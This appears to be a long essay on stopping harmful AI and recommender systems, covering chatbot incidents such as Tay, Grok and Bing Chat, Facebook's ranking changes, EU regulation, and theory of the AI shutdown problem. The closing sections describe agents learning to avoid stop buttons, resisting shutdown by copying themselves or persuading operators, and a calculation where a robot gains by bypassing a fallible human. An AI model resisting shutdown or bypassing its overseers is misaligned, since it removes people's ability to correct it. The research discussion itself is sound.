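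xAI said it disabled the replies because of increased abusive use. Tay's makers had met the same difficulty: once word spreads that a public bot will produce something shocking, people come to provoke it, and the harm per hour rises.

In May 2025, Grok kept raising the subject of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and announced stricter reviews, The Decoder reported. The company also promised a "24/7 monitoring team", according to SpaceDaily. If that team was working on the night of 7 July, it either missed the replies or did not act on them, though there may have been few replies to see before morning.

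It is also uncertain when the trouble began. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers asked whether tests before Grok's 4 July update had shown any sign of it. If that update contributed, the delay was closer to four days than to 16 hours.

PolitiFact found that by about 4 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July, the Grok account had announced that xAI was removing the posts. The account also said that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI later deleted the faulty instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered the posts to check that the problem was gone. It also added monitoring and checks before release. xAI's other Grok services kept running throughout.

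| | Tay | GPT-4o | Grok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change that started it | Release of a bot that repeated and learned from users, followed by an organised attack | An update that gave more influence to users' ratings | An update that restored retired instructions |
| First warning | Complaints from Twitter users, hours after release | Testers' doubts before release | Bad replies that staff saw on the morning of 8 July |
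| Stop | Account offline | New system prompt, then rollback | Replies on X disabled |
| From change to stop | At most 16 hours | Over 3 days to the new prompt, about 5 to the end of the rollback | About 16 hours |
| From warning to stop | Unknown, but under 16 hours | Over 3 days | Roughly 3 to 9 hours |
| Lasting fix | Tay stayed offline, and its successor avoided sensitive topics | Tests for flattery, and a promise to block launches over behaviour | Instructions deleted, more monitoring and testing |

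### The session limit on Bing Chat

In February 2023, just after opening a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot in its search engine, Microsoft tried a limit that did not depend on anyone noticing a bad reply. Wang and colleagues recount that a journalist spent two hours trying to steer the chatbot back to ordinary search while it declared its love for him. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, Microsoft reported that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the model repetitive or provoke replies in a tone the company had not intended. It thought long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

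On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation. The session limit was a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble.

The turn limit also ended harmless conversations. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and it told Fortune (2023) that 90 per cent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. But within days it acknowledged many requests to bring long chats back. By June it allowed 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Thirty turns is twice the length at which the trouble had begun, so Microsoft was presumably relying on other improvements by then.

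Microsoft also said that internal testing would not typically reveal such long sessions. Thurrott's *Microsoft Fiddles with Bing AI Chat Limits Again* calls this disingenuous, because employees had raised concerns about the chatbot in November 2022. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* cites a forum post from the same month in which a user in India described a secret preview that was misbehaving. Some people had therefore seen signs of trouble three months before the limit, though those who planned the launch may not have expected it.

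### A toilet paper price in 2026

A suspension may also leave a company with false statements to correct. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI customer service agent in July 2026. A customer had received an email saying that a subscription would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typing error for 48, but when the customer questioned the increase, the agent confirmed it. The customer then believed that the price per roll was more than doubling, when it was rising by about 5 per cent.

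A person had made the original mistake, and the agent presented a doubtful figure as confirmed. Suspending the agent kept it from misleading anyone else, but only a correction could help the customers it had already misled. A business that keeps records of its chats can find those customers and write to them. Microsoft could hardly have done the same for everyone who had read Tay's tweets.

Companies sometimes adjust an agent instead of switching it off. CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026) reports that the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths began adjusting its assistant Olive after learning that it was telling callers stories about an angry mother. This is reasonable when the replies are strange but do little harm.

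### Harm in private conversations

Thousands of strangers could see what Tay and Grok posted, and many complained, but usually only one person reads a private chat. In November 2026, Apple removed the app Talkie AI from its App Store worldwide after reports alleged that its AI characters had sent sexual messages to children. The app had 11 million monthly users, according to *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026). A child may not recognise such a message as wrong, or may be too embarrassed to tell anyone. Removing an app from a store stops new downloads but doesn't delete the copies already on people's phones.

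Harm from private messages is hard to notice even when people report it. If one reader in a thousand reports a harmful message, a public post with 10,000 readers brings in about ten reports of the same message, which staff can hardly overlook. Ten thousand harmful private messages with one reader each also bring in about ten reports, but each report is about a different message and can look like an isolated complaint.

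Averages can also hide the harm. If an update raises satisfaction by one point for each of 999 users and lowers it by 100 points for one other, average satisfaction rises by about 0.9 points, and a company that watches only the average will see an improvement.

Companies therefore often learn of such harm when a user makes it public. In February 2024, Microsoft investigated its chatbot Copilot after users posted disturbing replies on social media. Fortune (2024) reported that Copilot had told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Microsoft said users had tried to trick Copilot into such responses. That may explain some of the examples, but people in real distress also write unusual things.

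Software can scan private chats without a person reading them, but checking single messages would miss some harm. A reply that encourages a user's suspicions may look harmless by itself and do damage only after weeks of similar replies. A scanner that follows each user for weeks could catch this, but it would intrude much further into their privacy. Testing long conversations before release avoids that intrusion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI with hostile conversations of several turns, and it examined the finished products as well as the underlying models. These conversations were still much shorter than the months of chat a user may have with a system they treat as a friend.

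### The five conditions

| Condition | Tay | GPT-4o | Grok | Talkie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone sees the behaviour | Yes, in public | Yes, before release | Yes, by morning | Mostly the children themselves |
| They recognise it as wrong | Yes | Only vaguely until Sunday | Yes | Perhaps not |
| They have the authority and the will to stop it | Yes, after some hours | Authority, but OpenAI chose to release | Yes, after some hours | The children had neither, while Apple controlled only its store |
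| The command works | Yes, until someone turned Tay on again | Yes, over about a day | Yes | Partly |
| The stop takes effect in time | No | No | No | No |

The Patriot crews failed to recognise their mistakes, whereas many people recognised Tay's and Grok's at a glance. The companies could also switch those bots off, but they did so too late to prevent harm, because the first seriously harmful message did its damage once somebody read it. On the failure reading, Tay and Grok were not runaways, since the first real attempt to stop each of them worked. On the capability reading, all three companies had acceptable systems throughout.

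The last row would show more benefit from shutdown if it counted only the harm that would have come later. If OpenAI had waited another week, more people would have taken bad advice from GPT-4o. A late shutdown is still worthwhile, but preventing the first harmful message requires filters, limits and pre-release tests.

### Overblocking and censorship

If a company can easily silence a speech system, a government or an angry crowd can press the company to do so, and the mechanism that blocks racist abuse can also block criticism of a president. Turkey blocked access to some of Grok's content in July 2025 after Grok insulted President Erdogan, according to Maginative (2025). Lui (2016) reported that Microsoft confirmed in 2016 that its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice filtered certain topics, but would not make clear whether these included politically sensitive ones.

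People usually reply that companies can intervene without shutting down a whole system. xAI disabled Grok only on X, and OpenAI replaced one version of a model while people kept using ChatGPT. After both interventions, users could still discuss any subject they liked.

However, a narrow intervention can restrict speech more than a shutdown. Some months after Tay, Microsoft released a successor called Zo and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. The filter was meant to stop bigots, but it turned away people whom bigots attack. When a Quartz writer told Zo "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim", it refused to talk about religion. When the message was just "I get bullied sometimes", Zo responded with sympathy. It also rebuffed a mention of a bar mitzvah but responded positively to talk of going to church.

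The filter did not reliably stop offensive replies either. Zo told a reporter from BuzzFeed News that the Quran was "very violent". A word filter checks the user's words, and people can reach a forbidden subject without using any word on the list.

Even an accurate filter will block many harmless messages if harmful ones are rare. Suppose one message in a thousand is hateful, and a filter catches 99 per cent of those but blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million messages, it blocks 990 hateful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten in every eleven blocked messages are harmless. This may be acceptable for a bot that posts in public, where one hateful message can reach thousands of people. It is harder to justify in a private chat with a teenager who wants help with bullying.

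Filters are also harder for the public to notice than shutdowns. Everyone could see that Grok had gone quiet on X, and xAI had to explain why. A user whose message Zo refused could not tell whether the cause was a rule, a fault or something in the message. Microsoft declined to tell Quartz why "bar mitzvah" set off a refusal, but Zo became less abrupt about some terms shortly after Quartz asked. Guarding against censorship therefore depends less on how narrow an intervention is than on whether outsiders can discover and challenge it. A company could publish its list of blocked topics and the number of messages it blocks. It could also check a sample of those messages for mistakes, since people whose harmless messages are blocked may never complain.

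## When would anyone know to stop a recommender system?

Microsoft's staff could tell from one of Tay's tweets that something was wrong. People who run a recommender system may have nothing comparable to read, because the system only chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. Every item it picks may be lawful, true and welcome to the person who sees it. Any harm may consist of millions of people each seeing slightly too much of something.

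### How a recommender ranks and learns

A social network's recommender typically goes through four steps, over and over:

1. It gathers candidate posts from friends, groups and popular strangers.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely this user is to click, comment, share or keep watching, based on what this user and similar users did before.
3. It combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts first.
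4. It records what the user does, and the next round of training uses those records.

The last step creates a feedback loop, which *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes as a recommender using data from users' interactions with its own output. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day, half about gardening and half about political quarrels, and clicks on 5 per cent of the gardening posts and 6 per cent of the quarrels. If the system divides the next day's posts in proportion to the clicks, the share of quarrels rises from 50 to about 55 per cent. After ten days, it is 86 per cent, although the user's tastes have not changed. Real recommenders are more complicated and are often designed to add variety, but they also learn from clicks that depend on what they showed.

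*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example with two film-watchers. Both rate a drama highly, so the system keeps recommending dramas to both and wrongly infers that they have the same preferences. Random recommendations would reveal the difference, but they would include many films the users dislike. The paper instead proposes a statistical correction for the system's influence on what users see. In the simulations of *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), users' behaviour became more alike with each cycle, and the users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be the most affected.

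A user can override one recommendation by hiding it. But in the gardening example, no single recommendation was a mistake. The user clicked on some of the quarrels, and each day's feed differed only a little from the previous day's, so only someone who compared the first day's feed with the tenth's would see a problem.

### How many people it takes to notice

To find out whether a new ranking formula harms people, a company can give it to one random group of users, keep the old formula for another group, and compare them. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

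n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the share of users who suffer the harm anyway, and δ is the rise the company wants to detect. With that many users, the test has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none.

Suppose 1 per cent of users sleep badly in a given month, and the new formula raises this to 1.01 per cent. Then p = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, so n is about 15.8 million in each group. On a platform with three billion users, 300,000 more people would sleep badly each month. An outside researcher with 2,500 people in each group could reliably detect only a rise of about 0.8 percentage points, which would nearly double the share of users who sleep badly.

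A platform with about 3 billion users could put 32 million of them, only about 1 per cent, into a test. But it would have to ask them how they slept, while it records their clicks automatically. Companies therefore tend to measure engagement precisely and well-being roughly, if at all.

Even a large test can miss harm that reaches both groups. If a new formula rewards angry posts, publishers may write more of them, and people on the old formula will see those posts too. The two groups may then look similar while the platform gets worse. A two-week test also can't reveal an effect that takes a year to develop.

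### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its personalised News Feed. A month earlier, Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) had announced the aim of encouraging "meaningful social interactions" and putting less emphasis on time spent. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being and expected some measures of engagement to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to show that the company had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

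Under the company's point system, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. An angry comment could earn as many points as a kind one. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected. Ignoring the multipliers, suppose a holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a significant comment. Its expected score is 0.5 points. A provocative article with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a significant comment has an expected score of 1.25, so it ranks higher although far fewer people like it.

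#### What staff saw

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people who used Facebook each day. But in the summer of 2018, repeated surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. That month, a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of reshared posts among people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

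Each of these signs had another possible explanation. BuzzFeed had lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and had a reason to blame the formula. Politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own insults. Nieman Lab reported that divisive topics and "angry" reactions were prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but noted that such content might have increased anyway. Petersen and Bor (2021) dispute the idea that social media turn otherwise peaceful people into trolls. The documents show well enough that publishers and parties adapted to the formula, but not how much angrier the public became as a result.

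#### Why the correction took so long

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped using predicted interactions from people further down a chain of reshares to boost civic and health posts. Early tests had shown that removing this boost reduced the spread of false content. Facebook says it began a similar correction for political and social posts in late 2019. Either way, the correction came about two years after the change, although the surveys had shown a problem within about six months. Most of the delay came from interpreting the evidence and deciding what to do.

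Staff wanted to extend the correction to other subjects. After an April 2020 meeting with Zuckerberg, the manager Anna Stepanov wrote that he was open to testing this, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI measured meaningful social interactions. A company has to weigh a correction's drawbacks, but here it would be using the measure that staff suspected of causing the trouble. If angry arguments produce many comments, a correction that reduces the arguments will lower the score, so the more effective the correction was, the more likely the company was to reject it.

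Restoring the old formula would not have immediately returned the platform to its earlier state either. Parties and publishers had spent two years learning what spread, and some European parties told Facebook they had even shifted their policy positions in response.

### The emergency measures of 2020

Facebook prepared temporary restrictions, which staff called "break the glass" measures, for the US presidential election of November 2020. Unlike the 2018 formula, these were meant to be switched on and off quickly. The company made 63 such changes to its news feed. The public knows the details of only 12, from a leaked draft memo, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack of 6 January 2021. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024), who helped write the memo, sets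 out when some of the measures applied.

| Measure | Between the election and 6 January | After 6 January |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show probable hate speech and incitement to fewer people | Off from early December | On again |
| Show posts with keywords about voter fraud to fewer people | Off from 30 November | On again, then off at the end of January |
| Limit posts from people who repeatedly shared false content | Off from December | On again for a time |
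| Limit low-quality news pages | Many of these limits off, but the limit on videos still on | Many on again briefly |
| Leave groups less than 21 days old out of recommendations | On | On |

For hate speech and incitement, Facebook cut a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post broke the rules. At 40 per cent confidence, it cut distribution by 40 per cent. This avoided an all-or-nothing choice about each doubtful post. Executives at first hesitated to act on low-confidence predictions, but Facebook could not reach most of the harmful posts without doing so.

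#### Why Facebook switched them off

Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the company had responded to signals such as spikes in reported content, and gradually turned some measures off as those signals returned to earlier levels. He added that many stayed on through the inauguration, and more than a month after the media had called the result. This is compatible with Jackson's dates, but the limit on voter-fraud claims ended only 23 days after the call. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Facebook had rolled back as many as 22 measures at some point after the election. Frances Haugen, the former employee who disclosed the documents, accused Facebook of restoring the old settings as soon as the vote was over.

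The number of reported posts was a poor measure of this danger. Groups using the slogan "Stop the Steal" were spreading the false claim that the election had been stolen, often through posts that broke no rules individually. Facebook's internal analysis, quoted by Fortune (2021), found that an early focus on individual violations "made us miss the harm in the broader network".

The signal became obvious on the day of the Capitol attack, when Facebook received about seven times as many hourly reports of incitement to violence as in the previous week, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Rioters began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m., and managers approved further measures at emergency meetings later that day.

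#### Would leaving them on have helped?

According to University College Dublin, Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues found that the measures cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24 per cent, and that the feed went back to its earlier practice in March 2021. This does not show whether keeping every measure would have prevented the attack, since the organisers also used other platforms and the president himself was making the false claims. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the riot on how Facebook had handled one set of measures. He is right that the rioters were responsible, but a company can still be at fault for lifting a precaution too early.

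Jackson reports that Facebook dropped some changes to groups after an internal study found that reducing harm this way greatly slowed the growth of groups.

### What happens when researchers change the ranking

Several teams have measured what users think and do after their feeds changed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, left X's ranking on but moved hostile political posts up or down. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed.

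| | Guess and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When | 2020 | 2024 | 2023 |
| Participants | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 1,256 | 4,965 |
| Length | Three months | Ten days, with altered feeds for the last seven | Seven weeks |
| Effect on political attitudes | None detected | Feelings towards the other party about 2 degrees warmer or colder on a 100-degree scale | More conservative opinions after switching ranking on, no detected effect from switching it off |

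In the Facebook and Instagram study, users on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Posts still appear in some order when ranking is switched off, and chronological order favours whoever posts most often.

Facebook also introduced its emergency measures while the study was running, so the researchers were partly comparing the chronological feed with a ranked feed that the company had temporarily cleaned up. Five social scientists raised this objection in *Science* in 2024, and the study's team stood by its results.

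#### Most users didn't notice

In the 2024 X experiment, a browser extension used a language model to check political posts for eight kinds of content, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. It counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four. The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) reports that cutting exposure to these posts by 91 per cent made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and raising exposure by 23 per cent made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The estimates are uncertain, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees.

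Afterwards, 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so a platform can't rely on its users to report a change of this kind, even if it affects how they feel about their fellow citizens. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but the team detected no such effect in the survey after the experiment. A company that only surveyed users later would have missed the change.

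The experiment had no detectable effect on engagement. That suggests a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing much business, but a study of this size is too small to detect a loss of 1 per cent, which a large company would care about.

#### Does switching ranking off undo its effects?

Gauthier and colleagues studied people who switched between a chronological feed and a ranked one, in both directions. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more conservative on several issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no detectable change in political attitudes. Neither switch affected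 partisanship or hostility between the parties.

A small sample does not explain the missing effect, since the second comparison had 3,759 participants and the first had 1,206. The estimated effect of switching off was 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of about 0.04, inferred from the P value. A full reversal would have been a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

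However, the experiment switched ranking on for one group of people and off for a different group. The first group had chosen the chronological feed, since X's default is the ranked one, and they may have been easier to influence in ways the researchers could not measure. The study found only that switching ranking off did not change the views of people already using the ranked feed. Comparing the two groups makes it plausible, but does not show, that switching ranking off fails to reverse the effects of switching it on.

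The accounts people followed support this inference. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. In a chronological feed, the share of posts they saw from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher. Users who switch ranking off keep the accounts they found through it, so some of its influence is part of U, the effect that a stop can't remove. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where most people had used ranked feeds for years.

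Whether a shift in opinion is a harm depends on more than its direction. Many people would object just as strongly to an unannounced shift towards liberal views. If a platform's owner wanted the shift, it would not be runaway behaviour, however objectionable it was.

Each of the three experiments changed the feeds of a tiny share of users, while publishers kept writing for the feeds that hadn't changed. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a whole platform changed its ranking. If Facebook had changed the formula for everybody, the Polish party might have gone back to friendlier posts.

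### The early stop of TikTok Lite

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's law on the largest platforms, has acted much faster than Facebook did. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app with a rewards programme for adults, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts or inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive behaviour. It was especially concerned about children, because it doubted that TikTok checked users' ages effectively.

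Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. On 17 April, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its assessment of the TikTok Lite Rewards programme (Lacourt, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, 2024). TikTok missed that deadline and an extended one. On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the programme. Two days later, TikTok suspended it for an initial 60 days and paused its launch elsewhere in the EU, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). On 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings began, the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme permanently legally binding. *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*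 (European Commission, 2024) gives the full terms.

The Commission could act within weeks because it only had to suspect that TikTok had skipped a required step, not show that anyone had become addicted. If it had waited for evidence of harm, the sample-size problem would probably have delayed it for months.

A regulator that stops a feature before any harm is visible will sometimes stop a harmless one. Nobody established whether the rewards were addictive, and nobody in the EU could find out after TikTok withdrew them. The case was also unusually easy because the programme had a name and a launch date, and TikTok could remove it while its recommender kept running. A change in the weights of a ranking formula is much harder for outsiders to see. An assessment before Facebook's 2018 change might also have been favourable, since the company believed the change would improve well-being.

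### Where each intervention failed or succeeded

| Condition | Facebook's 2018 formula | Facebook after the 2020 election | TikTok Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone sees the behaviour | Yes, in surveys after about six months | They saw posts, but largely missed the movement | The Commission saw the feature, but no harm yet |
| They recognise it as wrong | Data scientists did | Not clearly until 6 January | The Commission suspected it |
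| They have the authority and the will to stop it | Staff had the will, and Zuckerberg had the authority | Authority, but little will before 6 January | Yes |
| The command works | Yes, for the subjects it covered | Yes | Yes |
| The stop takes effect in time | No | No | Probably, if there was harm to prevent |

Facebook could change its ranking whenever it liked, so its system was acceptable throughout on the capability reading, which requires only that people be able to intervene. But when harm is slow, a company has time to learn of a side effect and decide to accept it. By April 2020, Facebook's leaders had heard the evidence and had chosen to correct the formula for some subjects and not others. The effect was unintended at first, but by then it was partly a policy, and a better stop button does not protect the public from harm that a company has chosen to allow.

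### A crisis power for sudden threats

The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission demand action in a crisis, defined as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The recital quoted by Hannes Snellman mentions wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large platforms to assess whether they contribute to the threat, take measures against it and report back. Prighter's *Recital 91* lists changes to algorithms among the possible measures.

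Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, the platform chooses the measures. This limits the Commission's power over what people can read, but it also leaves the choice to the company whose system may be at fault. If the Commission finds the measures ineffective or disproportionate, it can require the platform to review them. The Commission can require action for up to three months and extend that period by up to three more. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* criticises the vague definitions, which leave the Commission with a great deal of power.

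An attack on a European parliament would probably qualify as a crisis, but a ranking formula that makes political debate a little nastier every month probably would not, because the circumstances may never become extraordinary at any one point. Even if the Commission did act, six months might be too short to show whether the measures had worked.

### A feed without profiling

Users of very large platforms in the EU can avoid personalised ranking without proving any harm. Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems* reproduces the rule, which requires these platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option not based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A chronological feed or a list of the most popular items can meet this rule. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court dismissed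 Amazon's request to annul its designation as a very large platform or at least free it from this duty.

The option to turn off a ranked feed suits people who don't want a company to predict their behaviour. It is weaker as protection against harm, because users have to choose it. In the 2023 experiment on X, 76 per cent of participants had been using the ranked feed, which was the default. People who don't notice that their feed affects them have little reason to switch, and much of the feed's influence may remain after they do, through the accounts they follow.

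Other duties in the Act could help outsiders notice slow harm. Very large platforms must assess their risks at least once a year, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Outsiders badly need this data because, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes, little is known about how Facebook's many ranking changes have affected the visibility of news. With good records, researchers could compare what people saw before and after a change. But they could not randomly assign 32 million users to two formulas, so they would still depend on the platform to test for the smallest effects.

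## Would a goal-seeking system let itself be switched off?

Facebook's ranking formula could not resist correction, because nothing in it represented the staff who might change it. Thornley (2024) makes a similar point in *The shutdown problem* about MuZero, a game-playing program that people can shut down whenever they like. The worry concerns agents that plan, have information about their own off switch, and can interfere with shutdown, such as by copying themselves to another server or persuading an operator not to press the button. In this theory, "prefers" describes what an agent tends to choose, not what it feels.

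An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct. An agent tasked with delivering coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so staying on helps it succeed. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same is true of sorting parcels or proving theorems, which is why researchers call self-preservation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that helps with many different final goals.

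This gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, but other reasons may outweigh it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on may serve some and damage others. A mathematical version of the argument concerns what most possible goals would favour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) replies that this tells us little about how any particular agent will behave. Developers don't pick an agent's goals at random. *ShutdownMod* (2026) notes that AI models have acted against shutdown in some experiments, though Thorstad considers the evidence too limited to show that future systems would do so in a catastrophe.

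### Learning to avoid the button

An agent can learn to avoid being switched off without any planning. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, imagine a robot that learns by trial and reward and sometimes tries random actions. If one of these blocks the way to its stop button, that trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot repeats the action. The robot doesn't have to detect the button. It could learn to lock a door if trials with locked doors last longer.

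*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives a milder example. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. If each job counts as one step, the average reward for outdoor work is 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

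They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. Whether an agent does so can depend on a small detail of its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

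- Q-learning: r + γ × (Q of the best action in the new situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (Q of the action the agent actually takes in the new situation)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

When a person forces the agent to stop, Q-learning still updates its estimate of future reward using the best action the agent could have taken, so the interruption doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the forced action, so the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can earn 0.9 per step in one place, or 1 per step in another where a person may force it into a move that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first place is worth 1.8 and the second is worth 2 without interruptions. But if people interrupt at least half the time, the second is worth less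 than 1.75 to an agent that counts the interruptions, so it stays in the first. Sarsa avoids this problem if it uses the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

Their proof requires that interruptions leave the agent enough freedom to explore, although the chance of interruption can approach certainty over time. An interruption must also replace the agent's own choice of action. If a person instead picks the robot up and carries it indoors, Q-learning may also treat this as part of the task. Riedl and Harrison suggest a button that feeds the robot a simulation in which it keeps earning reward while a person moves the real machine. This works only as long as the simulation is convincing.

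Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all algorithms can be repaired so easily, and mentioned policy-search methods as a doubtful case. Developers commonly train language models with methods from that family. An agent that ignores interruptions also won't prepare for them. If its owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, they would want it to finish or save its work first, and Orseau and Armstrong thought that getting it to do so might need a completely different solution.

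### The off-switch game

A planning agent could work out what a shutdown would cost it even if it had never experienced one. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when such an agent would still choose to leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to a human is U. The robot's goal is to maximise U, but it is unsure what U is. It has three options:

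- bypass the human and carry out the plan, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the plan and wait while the human either allows it or switches the robot off

A rational human who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is greater. Averaged over everything the robot thinks possible, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the robot can only choose between acting, worth E[U] on average, and switching off, worth 0. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

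E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the plan might be good and might be bad.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the plan exactly when it is bad. The robot gains from the switch because the human's decision gives it information it lacked. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but it would do so whether the plan was good or bad, so the robot would have a reason to protect itself against lightning but not against this human.

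### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the robot is more confident, with U = +10 at probability 0.95 and −20 at 0.05. Acting is worth 8.5. Waiting for a perfect human would be worth 9.5, but real supervisors make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong choice 20 per cent of the time, waiting is worth

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

The robot does better by bypassing the human. This isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

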